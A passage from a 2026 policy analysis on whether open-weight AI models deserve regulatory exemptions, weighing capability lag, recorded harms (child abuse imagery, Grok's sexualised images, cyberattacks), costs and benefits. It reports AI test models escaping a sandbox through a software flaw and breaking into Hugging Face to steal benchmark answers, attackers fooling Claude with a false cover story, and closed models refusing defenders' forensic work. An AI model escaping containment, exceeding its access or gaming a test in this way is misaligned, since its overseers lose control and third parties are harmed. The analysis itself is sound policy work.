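Other testing choices probably understate the danger. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, and CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss further for the harmful task, but neither AISI nor CAISI did this with the models they tested.

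A simple measure of lag also leaves out price. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, someone could try about 70 times with V4-Pro. The extra attempts could make up for a lot of unreliability, though they won't help with a step the model can never manage.

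None of the tests measured how much more harm people do once they have the model. They provide part of the evidence needed for the fourth of the six steps, but they don't establish how many attackers were held back by a lack of skill, or how well ordinary companies' defences would work.

### Whether a shrinking lag supports an exemption

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, much like Toner's "adaptation buffer". Anthropic tried to use it that way by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders from April. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months later.

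Finding a flaw protects users only once they receive the fix, and the fix itself can help attackers. Open-source developers often publish a fix in the code before they send out the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, with each attack costing roughly $1,000 and needing only one click from the victim. A lag of four months may be enough for a company that updates its software every week, but probably not for a hospital with old equipment.

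On this view, the case for exemption weakens as open models catch up with the leading ones. When open models were most of a year behind, a government could leave them untested and assume that defenders had already dealt with anything those models could do. That assumption becomes less reliable as the lag shrinks.

Some people draw the opposite conclusion. A column in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to focus on security instead of guardrails and export bans. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies whose services a government can control, and that this assumption fails for models like K3. Clark does not draw the same conclusion as the column.

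If controls on closed models provide only a few months' delay, they are worth less, which is an argument for lighter rules on every model, not just open ones, and for more spending on defence.

The short gaps between open models are a better argument for leniency. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, and GLM-5.3 followed in August. If Moonshot had kept K3 closed, attackers would have waited at most five weeks for something stronger. At the invented rate of 0.3 points a year, that delay comes to about 0.03 points. A rule that stopped only Moonshot would have achieved very little. The calculation changes if the rule covered both companies, or if Z.ai released GLM-5.3 partly because Moonshot had released K3.

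The lag matters only for the few most capable open models. A small company that publishes a model well behind GLM-5.3 adds almost nothing to the danger from hacking, so exempting it would do little harm. For the most capable models, the timing of a test matters more than whether one happens. Once the weights are public, governments can examine a model without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3. But CAISI published its findings on 17 September, when the model had already been available to download for weeks.

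## Harms recorded with open and closed models

Benchmarks measure what a model can do, but not how often people use it to hurt someone. Evidence of actual harm has to come from hotlines, police, journalists and AI companies, and its quality varies widely. The evidence is strongest, and most damaging to the case for open models, on sexual images of children.

### Child sexual abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, runs Europe's largest hotline for combating child sexual abuse imagery. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

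The total rose 14% in 2025, but the number of still images fell by about a third. The rise implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them stills, compared with 4,586 stills in 2025. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports 6,310 stills for the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. These changes may partly reflect where analysts look, so they are a poor guide to how much material exists. AI images made up 1% of the abuse images the Internet Watch Foundation acted on in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

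These figures don't show which models the offenders used. The evidence on that comes from analysts who read offenders' forums on the dark web. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for this crime because they run offline, accept any prompt and have no real moderation. Some forum users warn each other against using cloud services such as Grok Imagine, the image tool of Elon Musk's company xAI, and some forums ban people who try to use them. The users fear that a company would keep their data and that someone could trace them.

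This is unusually good evidence for Harris's claim that bad actors prefer open models, because the offenders explained their choice to one another. Strictly, they object to any model that runs on someone else's server, which would include a hosted open model. They want to run the model on their own machines, and they need its weights to do that.

Forum users may not be typical, though, because someone who makes such images with a phone app has little reason to join a technical discussion on the dark web. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* notes that the charity also found sexual images of children aged 11 to 13 that people had made with Grok's standalone app.

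*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the arrival of open diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, as a "significant step-change" that let people without technical expertise misuse the technology. Many offenders now use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that can be done on an ordinary laptop. It produces a small add-on file that changes a model's output without altering its original weights.

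On one dark web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims. One victim, whom a charity calls Olivia, is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained models on images of her abuse. The original model's developer can do nothing about these add-on files once they are on someone else's computer.

Legislators have responded by targeting the people who adapt the models. Under British law, developing a model designed to produce realistic abuse material carries up to five years in prison, The Free Press Journal reports. The offence does not cover the company that published the original model. In March 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation noted that no US federal law explicitly made such image generators a crime. It also warned that it cannot see much of the material, which is on offline devices and encrypted networks.

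In the first half of 2026, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down received 420 reports from children who believed the images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that AI may not have been involved in every case.

### Altered image models on public sites

People also share altered image models on ordinary websites. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight such sites with 99 keywords, most of them taken from the sites' own lists of forbidden uses. They had GPT-5 sort the models by the uses their descriptions advertised, and two experts checked samples of its work. They counted 23,947 models advertised for at least one harmful use. The most popular had more than 19 million downloads, and 1,105 of the models fell into the category of minors in sexual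 contexts.

The headline number sounds worse than it is, partly because Wang and colleagues call a use harmful if any of the major sites prohibits or restricts it. That definition covers a lot of legal material. About 76% of the models offer sexual or nude content, including pictures of fictional adults, and 38% infringe intellectual property. They also count every version of a model, and every copy on another site, as a separate model.

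They also found that about 41% of the models had copies on other sites, and 12% were still accessible after the original site had banned them, because an archive site with no content policy kept links to working copies. When Civitai, one of the most popular sites, tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, a large number of models appeared on the archive the next day. A ban by one host therefore does little if other hosts don't follow it. However, two firms offered 3,930 of the models as online services. Each use of such a service goes through the firm, which could stop offering it.

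*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face made to depict identifiable people, many of them intended for sexual images despite the sites' terms. People began making these models at a faster rate after August 2024, when the open image model Flux came out. The older Stable Diffusion was already available for the same purpose, so the increase is some evidence against the argument that one more open model adds nothing.

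A year later, Wang and colleagues found only 935 models in their category for real people's likenesses. But their search used just ten keywords for that category, and a model named after an actress might match none of them. The two studies therefore can't show whether the number of such models fell, let alone whether the sites' moderators reduced it.

Wang and colleagues traced 668 models to a single commercial campaign that built models to order and had completed 914 commissions.

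### Grok's image tool

The largest surge of sexualised images on record came from a closed service. On X, the social network that xAI owns, users could reply to a photo and ask the account of xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter the person shown. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that demand rose sharply on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. From then until 8 January, the account posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

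New York Times reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk once sued, put the share at 65%, or about three million, based on a random sample of 20,000. Its count also included sexualised images of men and children. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images.

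The differences come mostly from definitions, and all three give a similar scale. The figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to 23,000. With so few examples, chance alone could put the true number about 20% higher or lower. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but the Center's definition of "sexual" included swimwear, so some of the images may not meet the legal test.

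X could have stopped this at any time. On 8 January it restricted image creation to paying users, and the number of images dropped significantly. A week later it blocked requests for pictures of real people in bikinis and similar clothing. Conger and colleagues point out that the restrictions didn't cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

Reuters then tested the new limits. Nine reporters gave Grok photos and told it that the people in them had not consented or would be humiliated, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The security firm Malwarebytes reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts, and with 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts. The samples are small, but the difference is large enough to show that refusing was technically possible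 and that xAI hadn't made Grok refuse reliably.

Vergnolle, a critic of X, cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The three annual risk reports that X had filed under the EU's Digital Services Act did not mention Grok. Harris assumes that the owner of a closed model wants to prevent abuse, but Musk's company had every control that Harris values and used few of them until governments began to investigate.

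The scandal still doesn't show that Grok's image tool would have been safer as a download. If xAI had published the weights, no restriction in January could have reduced the output, and people could have trained the model on pictures of particular victims. But a downloaded model doesn't automatically post its pictures on a social network. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center, said that earlier "nudifying" tools never had Grok's distribution or ease of use. Much of the harm came from humiliating women in public, which depended more on X than on the model.

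Regulators also had a company to investigate. The European Commission's investigation of Grok was still open in early December 2026, nearly a year after the images. The British media regulator Ofcom's inquiry into Grok was still open in October, when The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) appeared.

### Cyberattacks

The best-documented attack in which people used an AI model as an agent also involved a closed model, Anthropic's Claude. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service, which it traced to what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic disclosed the attack that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.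 *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, says that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own.

The attackers got past Claude's refusals by falsely telling it that it was working for a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic's monitoring detected the campaign, but only after it had begun. This account comes from Anthropic, concerns events on its own servers, and makes the company look vigilant. But Anthropic also admits that spies fooled its model, which gives the account some credibility.

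With a downloaded model, the attackers might not have needed a cover story, and no developer would have seen the activity. They still chose a closed model, most likely because it was better at hacking. Open models lagged further behind then than they do now, so the group's choice in 2025 is weak evidence of what it would use today.

Anthropic keeps finding people who misuse its models. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 actors under the company's September 2026 misuse report. They aren't necessarily all hackers, and a longer list may just mean that Anthropic is searching more effectively. Bengio and colleagues also rely on security analyses by AI companies when they report growing evidence that AI is being used in real cyberattacks.

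Attacks with open-weight models are harder to confirm. A victim's security team may recover the attacker's code but usually can't tell which model wrote it. To find out, investigators would need to seize the attacker's computer, find the model in the malware, or get records from a host that ran the model. Comparisons of the number of known attacks are therefore uneven, because a company can search its own logs for misuse of its closed model, while investigators of open-weight attacks depend on luck.

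### Fraud and influence operations

The record is less complete for fraud and propaganda. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI in scams, fraud and blackmail well documented, but they say systematic data on how common or severe it is is limited. They also cite experiments in which AI-generated content could influence people as effectively as content written by people. Such experiments show what propagandists could do with a good model, open or closed, but not what they have done.

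Providers of closed models have published some cases of misuse, such as the state-linked hackers whom Microsoft and OpenAI caught using their services. With open models, researchers have to look for traces of misuse, and Wang and colleagues found a few. One network used deepfake and pornographic image models to attract buyers for services that use AI to run large numbers of accounts on TikTok and the Chinese platform RedNote.

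The same study found 58 models advertised for spam and deception and 20 for political misinformation. These low counts are weak evidence that such misuse is rare, because the study covered only image generators, and a propagandist can fake a photo of a politician with a general-purpose model that isn't advertised for deception.

A particular scam is also hard to trace to either kind of model, because a fraudulent email looks the same whether it came from a closed chatbot or an open model on a laptop. Scammers who send millions of messages have a reason to avoid a service that limits or logs their output, as Harris argues. But there is no public record of scammers discussing that choice, as offenders did on the abuse forums that analysts observed.

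### Biological weapons

Most of the public evidence on biological weapons comes from tests and precautions. Bengio and colleagues, in their list of the year's main developments, report actual attacks under cybersecurity but only concerns and precautions under biology. We can't use these to compare biological attacks made with open and closed models.

Even a perfectly clean record would prove little. Take two of the invented figures from the earlier example and suppose that the yearly chance of a serious attack is either 2% or 5%. The chance of getting through three years without one is then:

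- at 2% a year, 0.98³, or about 94%;
- at 5% a year, 0.95³, or about 86%.

Three years without an attack are likely whether the annual chance is 2% or 5%, so they don't show which is right. It would take about 96 such years for the evidence to favour 2% over 5% by twenty to one, and even at 2%, more than one attack would be expected in that time.

The calculation also depends on the risk staying the same, which it doesn't. A quiet 2024 is evidence about that year's models, but very weak evidence about a model released last month that can do things no earlier open model could. To assess the risk of rare disasters, governments have to rely on tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, despite their weaknesses, because the alternative is to wait for an attack.

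### Who can see the misuse

Companies find misuse of closed models by looking through their own records, but most misuse of downloaded models leaves no such record. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails under test*, a commentary on terrorist use of AI, reports that open models had almost no guardrails once people had modified them to stop refusing requests. This shows that terrorists could misuse these models, but a test can't show how many have done so.

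Unequal detection rates can badly distort a comparison of recorded harms. Suppose criminals misuse closed models 100 times in a year and open models 300 times. If companies detect and report 30% of the closed-model cases and investigators discover 2% of the open-model cases, the public record will contain 30 closed-model cases and 6 open-model cases. Closed models would appear to be misused five times as often as open models, when they were actually misused a third as often.

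Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the numbers can't be corrected for undetected harms. It would also be wrong to treat the lack of evidence as proof that open models have caused a huge number of them.

Harm from closed models can also be undercounted, because a company may see misuse and say nothing, or fail to look for it. The public could count Grok's images only because its account posted them publicly, and nobody outside the company can count the images people made in the app. Altered open models are often on public websites, where researchers can count them without anyone's permission. But the number of models or downloads doesn't show how many abusive images people made with them.

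This problem is smallest for child abuse imagery. The images circulate, so a hotline can find them whatever model the offender used, and some offenders talk about what they do.

### Which reading fits each harm

The record supports different readings of "greater threat" for different harms.

| Harm | Is a given model more dangerous open? | Do open models do more harm as a class? |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse images | Yes. Offenders train models on real victims, and nobody can recall the results | Probably. Offenders say they prefer open models, but no count separates the two |
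| Sexual images of adults without consent | Yes, for a model whose owner enforces its rules; less clearly for one built into a social network | Unknown. The largest recorded burst came from Grok, and nobody can count private output |
| Cyberattacks | Probably. Monitoring exposed the 2025 espionage campaign and could not have done so on the attackers' own machines | Not shown. The best-documented case is closed, but closed cases are much easier to find |
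| Fraud and influence operations | Plausible, with little direct evidence | Unknown. The output rarely reveals which model produced it |
| Biological weapons | Past cases can't settle it; the answer depends on tests of ability and safeguards | Past cases can't settle this either |

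## The case for exempting open models

Records of misuse leave out what people gain from being able to download a model. In July 2026 a group of companies tried to draw Washington's attention to those gains. Officials had accused Moonshot of copying American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Many firms feared that a ban on open weights would follow. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face, signed an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, listed in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

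The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, strengthen competition, give customers control over their own data and let outsiders find flaws. They also think defenders need models as good as the ones attackers use. They admit that a developer loses control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They ask the US government for computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared data and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They do not explicitly ask for an exemption from testing or documentation, so anyone who uses their arguments to support one has to show that those duties would deprive the public of these benefits.

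Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a company post. He denied ever wanting a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with much of the letter, including its points about customer control and, for some uses, competition. But he disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

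### Competition and price

Any company with enough servers can sell access to an open model if the licence allows it, so sellers have to compete, whereas the developer of a closed model sets its price. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) summarises a study of prices and usage on OpenRouter, which found that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average, although open models routinely reached 90% or more of their performance on common benchmarks. Closed models still took 96% of the revenue. Nagle and co-author Daniel Yue estimate that customers worldwide would save about $24.8 billion a year if they chose models on price and measured performance alone.

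That figure has little bearing on regulation, because customers could save that money today and choose not to. Some may have good reasons, such as the contractual assurances that closed providers can offer. The more relevant figure is what customers would lose if open models disappeared, which Nagle and Yue estimate at $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, or at most 5% of the possible savings.

The loss would probably be greater now. Open models handled roughly a fifth of usage in the 2025 study, but *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, reports that they more recently handled 69.1% of the text OpenRouter processes. Closed developers might also raise their prices with less competition. But OpenRouter accounted for only about 1% of global spending on such services in the study, and its customers can switch models unusually easily. Nagle also advises the Linux Foundation,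 which signed the letter.

Start-ups that build on open models have the most to lose from a ban. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies". A duty to test or report is much milder, and one that covered only the most capable models would preserve many of the savings from using open models. The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) describes organisations that use open models for simpler or less sensitive tasks and reserve proprietary ones for complex work. The simpler tasks don't require the kind of model that worries governments.

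### Research and outside scrutiny

Someone with a model's weights can inspect its internal signals, retrain it, and repeat an experiment on the same version years later. Customers of a paid service can usually do little of this. Researchers who test whether safeguards survive fine-tuning need this access. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, adds that buyers and regulators can check an open model for hidden faults, such as a tendency to put backdoors into code, before they rely on it. Specialists can also adapt open models, and by August 2025 people had shared about 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 of Llama.

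The letter's signatories also compare this scrutiny with open-source software, where public inspection can make a program more secure. The comparison only partly works, because a programmer who finds a bug can often rewrite the faulty lines and publish the fix, while a researcher who finds that a model can help with an attack has no faulty lines to rewrite. Even if the developer trains a safer version, attackers can keep the old one. To that extent, Amodei's doubt about safeguards seems right.

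Researchers can learn a lot from modest models, as *Deep Ignorance* shows. But the results may not carry over to much larger models, so researchers have a reason to want some large models with open weights. They would also want the developer's own test results, which an exemption could deny them.

### Privacy and national independence

A hospital that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to send patient records to an AI company. If it uses a closed service, it depends on the provider's promise to keep the records confidential. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says open models remain important for professional uses such as sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing.

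Countries have a similar reason to want open models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI needs. China and the United States together had 49 regions with such chips, while the rest of the world had 52. A government without a large computing cluster can't train a leading model, but it can download a smaller one and adapt it to local languages and laws. The American order that cut off Claude Fable 5 in June showed foreign customers how abruptly they could lose a closed service. Canada's 2026 AI strategy presents open-source AI as an alternative to relying on a few proprietary systems.

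A country that downloads a Chinese model can keep running it whatever Beijing or Washington decides, but it still depends on the developer for the next version. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, concedes that the same freedom lets people remove safeguards and run models unsupervised, and proposes building controls into chips to make openness safer.

None of this requires exempting the developer. A hospital gets the same privacy whether or not the developer had to test and document the model. The argument is stronger against rules on who may download or use a model, because those rules would apply to the hospital directly.

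### The break-in at Hugging Face

An attack in July 2026 gave supporters of open weights their best example of defence. It began inside OpenAI, which was testing the hacking ability of models including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced their refusals and left off the usual classifiers to find the limit of what the models could do. The test, called ExploitGym, ran in an isolated environment whose only route to the network was a server running Artifactory, a program that fetches and stores software packages.

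The models found an unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to get out. They then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to ExploitGym, and began attacking it on 9 July.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software, which allowed the intruder to run code on one of its machines. The intruder then collected passwords and other credentials and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend. The models obtained test solutions from a production database. Most of their 17,600 actions failed, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, but enough succeeded for the attack to work. The attack ended on 13 July.

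Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort real threats from routine alerts, flagged the intrusion. To work out what the intruder had done, staff first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which Forlini reports "refused a large part of that work". The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Running it there also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company.

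Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts how OpenAI found out. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI staff asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials they had found in their own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

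### What the incident shows about defence

Safeguards on closed models got in the way of people responding to a real attack, and an open model let them carry on. The Indian Express reports that several security researchers had already complained that guardrails on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 blocked defensive work. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before they need it.

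Some retellings give GLM-5.2 too much credit. Brian Williamson, writing for the think tank CEPA, says it succeeded in "defusing the danger", and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) says Hugging Face used it to detect the breach. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the forensic analysis and doesn't name the model it used for monitoring. The Cato Institute, in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, wrongly names Claude as the attacker; Claude models were the ones that refused to help.

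Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A provider can deal with the refusals by checking who its customers are and lifting some safeguards for defenders. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face afterwards, through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. But such a programme is of little use unless a company joins before an attack, and the company still has to send its logs to the provider. The provider can also withdraw access, as Anthropic had to do with Mythos in June.

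The attack casts doubt on the label "secured", because OpenAI had full control of its models and still took until 20 July to connect them to the break-in. But OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards for the test, so the incident is poor evidence of how its public services behave. It is also no evidence that open models are safer, because anyone can deliberately run an open model without safeguards. Many of the lessons for security teams are old. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating any system that executes code and using credentials that expire quickly.

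If open models had faced the same duties as closed ones, Hugging Face might not have had GLM-5.2 in time. A duty to write documentation would hardly have mattered, but a compulsory delay might have. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, and a 30-day wait starting then would have kept it from Hugging Face until 16 July, after the staff had needed it. The staff could have tried an older open model, which might have been good enough. A developer could also avoid some of the delay by having the model tested while it prepared the release.

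### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

The signatories draw their defence argument from cybersecurity, where it is fairly plausible. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can find the same flaw for the software's owner, who can fix it for every user. Williamson cites the security expert Anne Neuberger's view that AI will ultimately help defenders more than attackers. The argument's main weakness is that many users install fixes late.

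Amodei's counterexample is the worry that a sufficiently capable model could let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Amodei compares this defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Giving both sides the same model wouldn't make them equal, because the attacker would need to succeed only once, while the defenders would have to test and manufacture a vaccine and get it to a large part of the population. AI might help them design the vaccine much faster, but it would help less with the other steps.

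As Amodei makes clear, this worry is about what future models may do. In 2025, OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss did not reach the company's "High" level in biology. But the danger only has to be plausible for Amodei to show that the signatories can't extend their argument from software to every other field. Amodei wants both open and closed models tested before release to settle such questions.

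### Commercial interests on both sides

Almost everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suspect regulatory capture, in which the largest companies get rules that keep out competitors. The signatories have interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers, and many of the smaller companies build products on open weights.

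These interests don't predict positions very well. OpenAI signed the letter within days of Axios publishing that article on 22 July. Google signed too, although both companies still depend on selling closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted. Amodei opposes stopping American businesses from using open models, and acknowledges that doing so would shield companies like Anthropic from competition.

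Anthropic's motive was a good reason to check its warning about GLM-5.3, and the warning held up when Irregular and CAISI tested the model themselves. Nagle's connection to the Linux Foundation is likewise a reason to look closely at the $24.8 billion estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

### What compliance costs

A developer that gives a model away can't pass the cost of regulation on to the people who download it. How much this matters depends on the size of the cost, and there are few good estimates of that.

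The cost of compliance looks small for large developers. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated it at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, under the strictest version of the rules then under consideration. The Future Society favoured stricter rules, and the final Act differs from that version.

A critic of New York's RAISE Act at the think tank AEI asked leading chatbots to read the bill and estimate the hours of compliance work for a frontier developer. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. New York later amended the bill. Chatbots are a weak source for such estimates, though the conventional alternatives may not be much better. An earlier AEI post called estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable".

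Even so, the two estimates are compatible. At an assumed $150 an hour, the chatbots' range comes to about $160,000 to $420,000. With the chip prices and speeds assumed earlier for Harris's cost test, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $139 million, so a year's compliance would add between 0.1% and 0.3%, which a company that can afford the training can also afford. Gounardes (2025) makes a similar point about feasibility in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had voluntarily signed the EU's code of practice, which weakens the claim that developers can't comply with such rules.

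The same hours would be ruinous for a small developer. A training run of 10²³ operations, where the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose, costs only about $139,000 on the same assumptions. Even the lowest of the chatbots' estimates would cost more than that. The comparison is artificial, because New York's duties don't apply to models that small and the EU's basic documentation should take less work. But it shows why a fixed amount of paperwork can stop a university lab but barely affect a large company.

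California and New York already deal with much of this problem through their thresholds for training computation and revenue. New York would be somewhat more demanding for a start-up that did train a frontier model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days.

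The estimates leave out legal risk, which may deter open developers more than paperwork does. AI Frontiers argues that closed developers can comply more easily with licensing and uncertain liability rules because they control who uses their models. An open developer can't estimate how much it might owe for what strangers do with its weights, so it may decide not to publish them. This is a good argument against open-ended liability, but a much weaker one against a duty that ends when the developer files a report.

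### From "valuable" to "exempt"

Openness can be valuable without justifying an exemption. Bridges are valuable too, and engineers still have to inspect them. An exemption makes sense if the duty would prevent useful releases, or burden them heavily, and the loss would exceed the harm that the duty averts. As a rough sum, a government should exempt a model from a duty when

p × V + (1 − p) × C > H

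Here p is the chance that the duty stops the release, V is what the public loses if it does, C is the cost of complying if the release goes ahead, and H is the expected harm that the duty averts. The table shows two cases with invented numbers. For the large developer, the duty is assumed to reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.01 percentage points, so H is $1 million.

| | Large developer, very capable model | Small lab, modest model |
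|---|---|---|
| Chance the duty stops the release (p) | 1% | 30% |
| Public loss if it does (V) | $50 million | $1 million |
| Cost of complying (C) | $0.4 million | $0.16 million |
| Expected cost of the duty | $0.9 million | $0.41 million |
| Expected harm averted (H) | $1 million | Close to zero |
| Result | Keep the duty | Exempt |

The large developer's case is close, and slightly different numbers would reverse it. The small lab clearly deserves its exemption, but it would deserve one even if its model were closed, because the project is small and the model is weak.

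Openness affects the calculation in two ways. An open developer keeps only a small part of the value it creates, so a given cost is more likely to make it give up, which raises p. Nobody can recall an open model, so finding a dangerous ability before release averts more harm, which raises H. A government can deal with the first problem by paying for the tests itself. The shared evaluation tools that the signatories request would help in the same way.

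Supporters of exemption also have to measure the benefit of a release, V, as strictly as they measure its risk. A release that adds little to what people can already download has both a small marginal risk and a small marginal benefit. If Kimi K3 added little danger because GLM-5.3 followed so soon, the public would also have lost little if Moonshot had kept K3 closed.

Recent evidence suggests that testing alone rarely stops a release. Moonshot released K3 and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 soon after safety tests. Neither case shows how developers would react to a regulator that could refuse permission to release a model.

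The EU's waiver for technical documentation does fairly well by this measure, because the paperwork would avert little harm. The exemption that the White House reportedly gave open models does worse, because it removes a test that costs a large developer little and could avert a lot. (A free-speech objection to such rules wouldn't depend on this sum, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all.)

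The AI Frontiers commentary opposes keeping open models behind the frontier and argues that governments should permit them by default. But it accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a body such as CAISI or AISI, and record why they decided to publish.

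## Which duties an open-weight developer can carry out

Harris thinks nearly the same rules can govern open and closed models. Nine of the recommendations in the 2023 article concern AI systems themselves, and they differ in how long a developer needs to keep control of its model. A developer can finish an audit before it publishes the weights, but after that it can't ensure that the images other people generate with the model carry a watermark.

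### Duties a developer can finish before release

Harris would have developers register every system above a threshold, including models they have already released. A regulator could block the release of a model that failed its tests, nobody could distribute an unregistered one, and developers who repeatedly broke the rules would lose their licence. An open developer can file the forms and wait for approval as easily as a closed one. But revoking an open developer's licence only prevents its next release, because people can keep running their copies of the last one, whereas a closed developer's service would end. Licensing can therefore prevent harm from an open model only if the regulator spots the danger before release.

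Some bills in Congress are harsher. According to AI Frontiers, which opposes them, these bills would license only low-risk frontier models for open release and make it a crime to upload or even download the rest.

Harris also wants developers to assess and reduce the risks of their more capable models and then submit to an independent audit. The developer's own staff would try to make the model do harm, and then outsiders would, on the assumption that attackers may be well organised. An open developer can do this, but it has to finish the tests and fix what the audit finds before it publishes the weights. It also has more to test. Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access to the weights and assessing the whole range of versions that other people might make, for example by fine-tuning the model, compressing it or merging it with another. They also cite evidence that removing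 safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models, so a developer should consider that increase before it decides how big a model to train.

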